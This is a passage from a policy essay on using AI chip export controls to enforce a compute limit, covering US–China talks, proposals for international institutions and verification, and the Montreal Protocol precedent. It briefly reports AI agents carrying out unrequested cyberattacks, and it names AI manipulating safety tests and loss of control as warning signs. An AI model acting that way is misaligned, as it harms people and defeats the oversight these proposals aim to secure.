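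American policy since 2025 has given China reasons to doubt both the threat to withhold chips and the promise to supply them in return for an agreement. The Trump administration first broke with the Biden administration's approach by licensing Nvidia's H20 chip for China, as Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), it agreed in August 2025 to let Nvidia and AMD resume sales if 15 percent of the revenue went to the US Treasury, and by December it had approved the more capable H200. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) found no sign that Trump had received anything from China for the H200 decision. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China can get chips by waiting, without conceding anything.

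The Commerce Department's chip rule of 16 November 2026 restricted China's access again, which makes a US threat to withhold chips more believable. It also makes a promise to supply them less believable, because it shows how quickly controls can tighten after being relaxed. Congress could also undo a president's promise. According to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a House committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026.

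China has also bought few of the chips it is allowed to buy. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China builds its own chip industry. The Carnegie Endowment had expected something like this, since Beijing had signaled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill the gaps. Threatening to withdraw the H200 therefore has less force than the chip's performance would suggest. Chinese firms rent American chips abroad, so they seem to still want the computing power, and threatening to cut off those rentals may have more force.

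### Where US–China talks on AI stand

Goldstein and Salib were responding to a sudden change of mood in the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The essay proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

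Neither government took up the idea. President Trump indicated he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering", Leicht and Singer report. Singer attributes the Chinese reaction partly to fear of American containment and thinks it may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the payoff example, such evidence would raise the value of pacing. If pacing with chips were worth more than 6, China would want to pace even without a threat.

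Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly the same, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Before the talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two sides to discuss pacing AI development.

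Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The pledge covers military uses of AI and does not cap training runs, clusters or national chip stocks.

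Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Bessent defended the new chip restrictions and, in AsiaOne's account, named no terms for lifting them. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. They have channels for negotiating the kind of bargain Goldstein and Salib want, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

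### The objection that the controls were built to win a race

American officials have mostly defended chip controls as a way to stay ahead. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, calling them a tool "to impose costs on adversaries". Anthropic has urged policymakers to tighten the controls so that democracies can secure a commanding lead. Critics of the bargaining view can fairly ask why China would believe that the controls would end once it agreed to slow down. If their purpose is to keep China behind, a deal on pacing doesn't remove the reason for them.

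Chinese commentary suggests that this suspicion is real. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. The column itself argues that existential risks cannot become bargaining chips. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (QOSHE, 2026) describes a similar reaction in Beijing, where an American advocate of a deal pointed out how slowly Washington and Moscow had moved toward cooperating on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A Chinese counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

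Amodei's position shows how hard it is to use chip controls both to keep a lead over China and to bargain with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei had suggested using controls to build a lead of perhaps two years and spending six months of it on safety. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) also disputes the idea that American pacing would let China win. Amodei's plan has the advantage of needing no trust from Beijing, but if the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give Beijing no reason to sign an agreement.

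The best reply is that leverage depends on what China stands to lose, whatever officials said when they adopted the controls. Governments often trade away measures that they introduced for other reasons, and the Trump administration has accepted a share of Nvidia's revenue in return for relaxing the chip controls. It could in principle relax them in return for a limit on training instead. The Nvidia deal is weak evidence for this, though, because China conceded nothing.

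The United States could make its promise more believable by first putting limits on its own laboratories that outsiders could check, then releasing computing power in installments as China adopted similar limits. Rented computing power suits the threat of a cutoff because the owner can end access quickly, but for the same reason it does little to reassure the customer. Chips already delivered to China would reassure it much more, but the United States could not take them back if China broke the deal. A mixture might work, with some chips delivered at each stage and the rest of the computing power rented.

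Such steps can reduce distrust but cannot settle a disagreement about the goal. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not accept permanent second place, the United States would have to offer terms under which it could lose its lead. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

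## The view that limits need a common institution

If American laboratories need to keep their lead, as Bessent said, then the United States is among the countries most likely to break a compute limit. Its companies own most of the world's AI chips and would still own them if every outsider lost its supply. Supporters of a common institution start from this problem. Most would keep the trade measures but want an international body, rather than the sellers, to decide which countries may buy chips.

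### Who would restrain the supplier states

Suppose the United States signed an agreement that capped training runs at 10^27 FLOP, and then let one of its companies exceed the cap. A million H100s, less than a fifteenth of the world's stock, running at 40 percent of their rated speed would reach the cap in about a month, so an embargo on new chips would come too late to stop the run.

The other supplier states could still threaten to make the next training run harder, because American companies need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. Haydn Belfield, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, considers this leverage in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, though he is addressing a different question, whether the United States should share a giant AI project with its allies. He thinks the allies could slow an American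 project by keeping these resources for one of their own. But the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defense against China, and Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain or France would take over. Taiwan therefore seems very unlikely to cut off the United States over a training run.

China could retaliate with its own export controls, for instance on rare earth metals, or it could end the agreement by racing again.

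A supplier state policed only by itself would also be tempted to be lenient with its own companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that if governments think loose rules give their companies an edge, they may compete to loosen them. An international body could not physically stop an American company, but it could make a finding that is harder to dismiss than a rival's accusation and that smaller allies could cite when they objected.

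### Revising, inspecting and judging

Someone has to keep revising the compute threshold. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, describes its own thresholds as guesses that need further study. It suggests that such details could be left out of the treaty text, much as each country settled the details of nuclear inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rather than in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Whether the threshold should rise or fall is also open to dispute. Belfield expects it to rise over time so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems, but the spread of better algorithms is a reason to lower it. Supplier states that tried to match one another's licensing rules would have to agree on the direction before they could agree on any figures.

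Inspection is harder, because the evidence of compliance includes a developer's code, data and model weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability to attest to another party's actions, and it wants this done without exposing proprietary information. Export controls do not provide this ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they rely on governments being able to check how buyers use chips after a sale and to notice when chips are re-exported through third countries, but do not give governments the means to do either.

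*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI study by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes how compliance could be verified. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centers and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in. Each data center would then record how its chips were used, and the operator would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

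So that its accounts could be checked, an operator would record everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. A small data center that both sides trusted would rerun a few segments and report only whether the results matched the saved copies. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that such a facility would take one to six years to develop, and said it might need new chips.

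One body should see all the accounts of chip use, because a forbidden training run could be split among data centers in different countries. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million at 40 percent of rated speed. If 20 data centers of that size each left 5 percent of their hours unexplained, each gap would look small, but together they would be enough for a forbidden run. Twenty national regulators who didn't share their records would miss it. Scher and Thiergart regard training spread across many sites as one of the main difficulties for verification.

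Two countries could manage without a central body. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated inspections of each other's missile facilities, and before that they relied on satellites and other national intelligence. Ten countries form 45 pairs, so a shared inspectorate is more practical. Intelligence agencies could do more of the monitoring if the limit were high. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably find secret AI data centers in general, but think it may be possible if the agreement covers only sites with more than 50,000 chips.

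Someone must also judge the evidence. Washington might excuse an American company that could not account for some of its data center's chip-hours but accuse a Chinese one. Under the bargain that Goldstein and Salib want, China would get chips in return for pacing, but Beijing will not expect to get them if it thinks Washington can declare that it cheated whenever that is convenient.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

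Belfield proposes a system modeled on nuclear control. The IAEA dates from 1957, and about a decade later the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that did not accept the agency's safeguards. In Belfield's proposal, an International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether countries met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country whose regulatory system the agency had not certified. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

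| Task | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Setting the rule | The agency develops safeguards, building on the work of national AI safety institutes and summits; governments put them into domestic law |
| Detecting violations | National regulators; chip companies, through a registry; the agency, by remote monitoring and eventually inspections |
| Judging them | The agency, by certifying a country's regulatory system or declining to |
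| Imposing penalties | Member states refuse chip exports; national regulators halt runs and penalize companies |

These safeguards would allow training runs above a threshold, which Belfield puts at 10^26 FLOP for now, but a company planning one would have to notify its government, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and submit it to outside tests. Companies might eventually need regulators' approval before starting such runs. Governments could add a compute limit to the safeguards. But Belfield wants the agency to promote frontier AI as well as police it, as the IAEA does with nuclear power, and an agency with that mandate might be reluctant to enforce a halt.

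Under the plan, the registry could start with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Sellers would then document every transfer, and whoever last signed for a missing chip would be held responsible. Later chips would have built-in security features. Members would withhold chips from countries that stayed out of the agency only in the last phase.

One of the security features, multiparty control, could also restrain the suppliers. Chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. Belfield proposes this as a protection against diverted chips, but if China or a neutral country held one of the keys, an American company could not start a run without that country's consent. The supplier states would have to agree to install the mechanism on their own companies' chips, and it would not affect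 the millions of chips already in use.

Without it, the design does little to restrain the suppliers in practice. TSMC makes most of the chips that American companies design, so if the agency refused to certify the United States, Taiwan would be obliged to stop shipping them to American customers.

Belfield also concedes that the agreement would give outsiders more reason to smuggle chips, find algorithms that need fewer of them, and build their own industries, though he notes that existing export controls already do this. He adds that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a division into countries that are allowed advanced AI and countries that are not, an old complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He expects the agency to begin without China, the most important holdout, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and Western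 fears of espionage.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a milder way to treat non-members. Members would still coordinate their restrictions on them, but tamper-resistant hardware could show that chips sold to non-members were being used as agreed. If the hardware worked, suppliers could make conditional sales that they now have to refuse.

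### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would leave the regulation of companies to national governments. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions by checking whether a country's regulators held companies to agreed minimum standards. They model it partly on the UN's civil aviation agency and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Countries with leading laboratories may prefer this to an agency like the IAEA, because domestic regulators would deal with the laboratories and foreigners would have fewer chances to learn the laboratories' secrets.

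Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. The import ban would cover much more than chips. It would presumably apply to a car designed with an AI model from an uncertified country, but a customs officer could not tell by looking at the car that such a model had been used.

| Task | Who performs it |
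|---|---|
| Setting the rule | The organization sets minimum standards; each country writes its own regulations to meet them |
| Detecting violations | Domestic regulators watch companies; the organization watches countries, and can monitor companies for governments that want the help |
| Judging them | The organization, by granting or refusing certification |
| Imposing penalties | Certified countries, through import bans and export controls in domestic law |

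Normally, a country that keeps trading with a violator gets the profits while every country shares the danger, so each has a reason to leave the punishing to others. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, the organization could address this by making enforcement a condition of certification. If South Korea, for example, went on selling memory chips to an uncertified buyer, it would lose its own certification and, with it, free trade in AI goods with certified countries. Countries would have to agree to abandon the duty to punish together in order to escape it.

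This works best against small and medium-sized countries. If the United States stopped enforcing the rules, the other members would have to expel it and cut themselves off from American AI. That would hurt many of them more than it hurt the United States, so each would have a strong reason to ignore the violation. The proposed board would include countries with and without frontier AI, technical experts, and civil society, partly to keep any one group from misusing the organization. But fair representation would not reduce the harm that members would suffer by penalizing the largest one.

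The plan also exempts AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues argue that governments should begin with civilian rules because private companies build most frontier models and arms control will take longer. That is a reasonable way to start a safety regime, but the exemption would leave a large loophole in a compute limit, since a government could move a forbidden training run into a defense program. The proposed standards need not include a compute limit, though Trager and colleagues add in a footnote that a carefully designed cap on training compute could help manage the risks and would affect only the leading companies.

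Other writers divide the authority differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee development above a compute threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping institutions. Overlap might suit rule-setting and inspection, where some duplication does little harm. It would work less well for judging violations, because a country condemned by one institution could point to another that had cleared it.

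### An agreement without trust

Both designs assume that governments want the institution. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who chaired FATF's Risk Group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries can distrust each other and need only agree on avoiding catastrophe. Neither gains from losing control of an AI system that can copy itself or build its own successors.

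Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit. These signs could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of chips. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards for it, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before anyone reached that capability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the sensible choice.

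Such a pact could be easier to sign than a fixed cap, since neither side has to stop anything today, but it would be harder to run. Two inspectors can agree on a count of chips but may well disagree about whether a model's attempts to fool its testers have become more sophisticated. The government whose laboratory would have to pause would have a strong reason to deny that they had. Wagman's approach therefore increases the need for a judge that both sides accept, or at least for indicators precise enough to leave little room for judgment.

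Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about motives. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

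Whether they are right about motives affects how much trade measures matter. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement needs penalties to survive. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained too, and races only out of fear. Wagman writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained, which is close to an assurance game. In that case, good auditors might hold the agreement together, and chip denial would be needed mainly for third countries. If either government would rather win than be safe, the other would need a remedy that auditors could not provide, even if they could tell it that it was losing.

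### What a central body could not do

Scher and Thiergart include shared export controls in their catalogue of mechanisms. Members would keep a common list of restricted countries, and chip exports to those countries would in effect need a license from an international authority. They warn, in a single sentence, that it seems difficult to make such an agreement robust against a country that later decides to break it. A supplier that defects can start selling to the restricted countries at once, and its own companies already have their chips. Putting an international authority in charge of licenses doesn't remove the problem, because the factories are still on the defector's territory.

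Defenders of decentralized enforcement can argue more generally that a central body depends on its strongest members to impose penalties, because it has no chips to withhold and no customs officers. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, as they would in the coalition that MIRI proposes. When the strongest member is the violator, an institution can document the violation and perhaps embarrass that member's government, but other states still have to impose the penalties.

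The body might also come too late. Belfield says that building these institutions may take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA had existed for more than a decade before states settled its model agreement on inspections. In 2023, Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of their proposed organization within six months of a global summit, but no government has founded it. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a ceiling adopted ten years from now would have to be about 59,000 times lower than one adopted today to block a model with the same capability.

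Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress toward global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Agreeing on a limit after a crisis might still work if the crisis is a serious cyberattack, but it would be too late if the crisis is the loss of control that the limit was supposed to prevent.

The usual answer is to start with a smaller group and existing tools. Trager and colleagues would let a few countries begin and admit others later, and Belfield sees stronger export controls as a way to keep the option of a Secure Chips Agreement open. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think it is too soon to tell whether a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime or an international monopoly is most feasible, so they recommend steps that would be useful under several arrangements. But because export controls already exist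 and the inspectorate does not, countries without chips would live under restrictions for years before anyone inspected the countries that sell chips.

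## The view that withholding chips defeats its own purpose

A country under chip restrictions for years has both a strong reason and the time to learn to make its own chips. If it succeeds, the supplier states lose their leverage, perhaps much sooner than if they had never used it. Liu and Lee (2026) make this argument about American export controls on China in *Strategic Stalemates*. They argue that the controls often unintentionally boost China's self-reliance and its research and development, and they doubt that the controls can work in the long term.

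The evidence for this view comes from controls meant to keep a rival behind, but the argument matters even more for a compute limit. MIRI's proposed halt might last for decades, and the supplier states would need to keep their leverage throughout.

### How an embargo could shorten its own life

Chinese AI companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have little reason to buy worse ones from a Chinese chipmaker, but under an embargo they have to. The chipmaker then gains customers, revenue, and feedback from the customers' engineers about what needs fixing.

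The prospect of those customers can justify developing products that would otherwise lose money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a substitute for a foreign chip costs $5 billion to develop. It will earn $1 billion over its life if the foreign chip stays on sale, and $8 billion if an embargo keeps it out. A company that expects trade to continue won't start development, but one that is unsure will start if it puts the chance of an embargo above four in seven, or about 57 percent. The threat of an embargo may therefore be enough to start development, as may an embargo that has ended, if companies expect another.

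Restricting chip design software had a similar effect, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The United States restricted exports of this software to China in 2025 and lifted the restriction a few weeks later. By then, Beijing had already moved funding to Chinese software companies, and its sense of urgency continued after the restriction ended.

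An embargo also deprives the supplier of revenue that it could have spent on staying ahead. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) describes this dilemma for chipmaking equipment. The United States can withhold the machines to gain leverage over China, but its equipment makers also need worldwide sales to keep their lead.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China. American firms could lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, while firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion between them and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. Only American firms leave the market in this model, so the small Chinese gain is weak evidence against the claim that an embargo hands the market to Chinese chipmakers. A compute limit would require all the supplier states to refuse to sell.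 Korean and Taiwanese firms could not then take the business, and Chinese firms would have much more of the market to themselves.

Countries that are not the target may also start looking for other suppliers. The American rule of November 2026 requires licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the chips might end up in China. A Malaysian data center operator that has done nothing wrong now has a reason to seek a second supplier. Nvidia told investors in May 2026 that export controls had already encouraged some customers outside China to "design-out" American chips.

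*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) offers satellite navigation as a precedent. Anyone could use the American GPS system, but China still built its own, BeiDou, and Russia restored GLONASS. Even Europe, an American ally, paid for a separate system, Galileo. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. The precedent may make independence look too easy, though, since money and time were enough to build satellites and nobody has shown they are enough to replace ASML.

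A country that runs AI on its own chips also escapes any controls that suppliers build into their chips, such as the remote permissions Aguirre proposes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on extreme risks from AI, lists this among the possible downsides of export controls, along with antagonizing China and pushing allies away.

### Who makes the argument, and what they have at stake

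Neither Liu and Lee nor the CSIS researchers sell chips. The CSIS researchers would keep export controls, but want them to be narrow, agreed with allies and kept out of trade negotiations.

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", as The Decoder reported. Nvidia has a large financial interest in this argument. It had just lost permission to sell its H20 chip in China without a license, and expected to lose $10.5 billion in revenue over half a year as a result, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia may still be right, since it sees more of the demand for AI chips than anyone else. But it also said in its May 2026 filing that the Chinese government has discouraged customers from buying its data center chips, including those designed to comply with American rules. China could therefore keep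 Nvidia out even if the United States let it sell.

Huang did not repeat the argument in December 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee was looking into chip smuggling. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but also that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

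The Trump administration has used a version of this argument to defend selling Nvidia's H200 to China. According to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025), the administration reasons that Nvidia will take customers from Chinese chipmakers and so deprive them of the revenue and feedback they need to improve.

China's government mostly objects on other grounds. The day after the November 2026 rule, its Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls, and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It said the rule would disrupt the world's semiconductor supply chains and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carries the statement in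 English. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern what happens abroad.

These are complaints about fairness and sovereignty, and neither official said that the controls help China's chip industry. If Beijing thought they did, it would have less reason to want them lifted. Chinese companies also have different interests. An embargo gives Chinese chipmakers customers, but Phillips-Robins reports that Chinese AI developers consistently name the chip shortage as the main thing slowing them down.

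Chinese state media say, with some reservations, that the controls backfire. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes an analyst who thinks a long halt in Nvidia's shipments would speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Another analyst in the article says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time", and names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. A state newspaper has a strong incentive to report that American policy is failing, so the second analyst's concession is more informative than the first analyst's prediction.

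### Whether controls make China less willing to agree

Some critics think the controls also make a safety agreement harder to reach. Paul Triolo argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, that American policy toward China has blocked progress on an international regime for AI safety. Triolo leads technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies on doing business abroad.

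Triolo reasons that no rules for advanced AI can work worldwide without China's government and companies, and that both take the controls as a sign that the United States wants to hold them back. American blacklists also make it harder for Chinese AI organizations to attend international conferences. Each government comes to believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will dominate the other, and then neither will discuss slowing down. Triolo would start with talks between the two governments, and would consider building confidence by easing controls on hardware used to run models rather than train them. Easing those controls would complicate enforcing a compute limit, because chips that run models can usually also help train them.

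"Blocked" has proved too strong. With the controls still in place, the two governments agreed on their AI dialogue and on the Shenzhen pledge about military AI, which came three days after the November rule tightened the controls. The Commerce Ministry also asked for a return to consultation in its angry statement. But none of these steps required either country to give up computing power, so Triolo may still be right about an agreement that required it.

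Goldstein and Salib expect the threat of losing chips to push China toward an agreement, while Triolo expects the controls to push it away from one. Either could happen, depending on whether China believes an agreement would end the restrictions. If it doesn't believe this, the sensible response is to build its own chips, and the money it spends on them makes the next American offer less attractive.

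### What China would have built anyway

The strongest reply to the critics is that China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls. Phillips-Robins points out that its strategy long predates the American restrictions on AI chips. The Cipher Brief cites an estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, that China's government has committed well over $150 billion to the chip industry for 2014 to 2030. That program began eight years before the broad controls of October 2022. A new Chinese chip therefore proves little by itself, because the effect of the controls is the difference between what China has built and what it would have built without them.

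The CSIS researchers accept that China had long wanted independence. They claim only that the controls sped up the effort and won over Chinese companies and research organizations that had been less committed to it. This is plausible because a government can pay for a chip factory more easily than it can make private companies prefer the factory's products.

The best evidence on what would have happened anyway comes from an earlier American rule. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods that might help the Chinese military. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the ones dropped from the list. Both groups were exposed to China's general drive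 for self-reliance, so a difference between them that appeared after 2007 was probably due to the rule.

Firms that lost their supplies raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent relative to other firms. The response came mainly from firms not owned by the state, which fits CSIS's point about which firms needed persuading. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before. They had probably filed few to begin with, because the share of suppliers filing any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

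There are two reasons for caution. First, officials dropped the 18 categories partly because they had less military use, and China's 2006 national plan for "indigenous innovation" may have favored militarily useful technology anyway. Second, an increase in patents doesn't show that firms could produce the goods they needed. The same firms' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign sellers did not fill the gap. An embargo can leave a country short of equipment for years even if it makes the country more inventive.

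Studies of the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods and technology, have reached conflicting results. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, studied 182 Chinese firms on the list and found that after listing they produced fewer patents than similar firms, and that those patents were cited less. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that listing significantly increased patent applications and research spending. However, their sample included only companies traded on China's stock exchanges, and such companies may have found it easier to raise money for research.

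The World Bank result and the 2007 result are easier to reconcile. A firm that loses an imported part can try to invent a replacement, but losing American research partners reduces its ability to invent. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply the sanctioned ones, much as Chinese suppliers patented more after 2007. This matters for AI chips because most of their chokepoints are in supplying industries, such as lithography and design software.

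### What would settle the question

The most useful study would repeat the 2007 comparison for chips. It would compare how quickly Chinese firms were catching up, before and after the controls, in products that the United States restricted after October 2022 and in similar products that it left alone. If the controls backfire, progress should speed up most in the restricted products, soon after each tightening. If China would have done the same anyway, both groups should keep to their earlier trends. But the United States restricts the products that matter most, and China subsidizes them for the same reason, so faster progress in those products could come from the subsidies rather than the controls.

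Purchases by private companies would be better evidence of the controls' effect than government spending, which was rising before the controls. The United States relaxed the controls in 2025 so that Chinese companies could again buy some Nvidia chips, but Fortune reported that Chinese regulators told them not to. That makes the companies' purchases weaker evidence, because they weren't free to choose. A defender of the controls can say that the regulators' instruction proves China wanted independence all along, and a critic can say that the controls convinced Beijing never to rely on American chips again.

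Controls could speed up Chinese chipmaking and still serve their purpose. Suppose China would match foreign chips in 2040 without an embargo and in 2035 with one. The embargo would deny China those chips until 2035, but the suppliers would lose their leverage five years sooner. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power by 2030 would accept that loss. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel making nearly the same point, that the restrictions will let China win in the long run unless AI does something in the short run.

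That trade would hurt a compute limit that had to hold after 2035. Some critics of chip controls suggest a compromise in which China can buy the chips but not the machines that make them. Phillips-Robins thinks the administration's plan to win customers for Nvidia would work best this way. The compromise suits a country that wants to keep its rival dependent, but not a coalition trying to enforce a limit, because an outsider could use the chips for training runs that the limit forbids.

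A coalition could instead make joining easier than building a chip industry. Joining would already be easier for most countries, but China has paid much of the cost of building its own industry, partly in response to controls that did not give it the option to join.

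## What the Montreal Protocol and other treaties show about trade bans on outsiders

Countries outside the Montreal Protocol faced a trade ban, which they could escape by joining. The United States has not offered China a similar way out of its chip controls. By September 2009 every country had joined the Protocol, a first for an environmental treaty. It is the closest precedent for a compute limit enforced through trade, although it deals with chemicals and had advantages besides its trade bans.

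Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and industry used them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronics. The original text required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998. Governments later agreed to a complete phase-out, by the end of 1995 for developed countries and by 2010 for developing ones. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021).

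### Article 4, clause by clause

The rules on outsiders are in Article 4. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the current wording as UNEP's *Article 4*.

Since January 1990, Article 4, paragraph 1 of the Montreal Protocol has required parties to ban imports of the main CFCs, and of the halons used in fire extinguishers, from non-parties. Later amendments extended the ban to more chemicals, each with its own start date.

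In the 1987 version of paragraph 2, which UNEP also publishes, the export ban applied only to developing countries that had joined. Developed countries could still export to non-parties, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, which the Protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. A developed country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 of them to a non-party would have counted as consuming 70 tonnes in 1992 and 100 tonnes in 1993. Under a ceiling of 80 tonnes, it would have exceeded its limit in 1993, giving it a reason to persuade its customer to join. Later amendments banned all parties from exporting to non-parties.

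Paragraph 3 extends the import ban to products that contain the chemicals. The parties listed six product categories, including car air conditioners, refrigerators, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to ban those imports. The parties never drew up lists for the chemicals added later. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the main producers had joined by then and that those chemicals would be phased out before any such ban could start.

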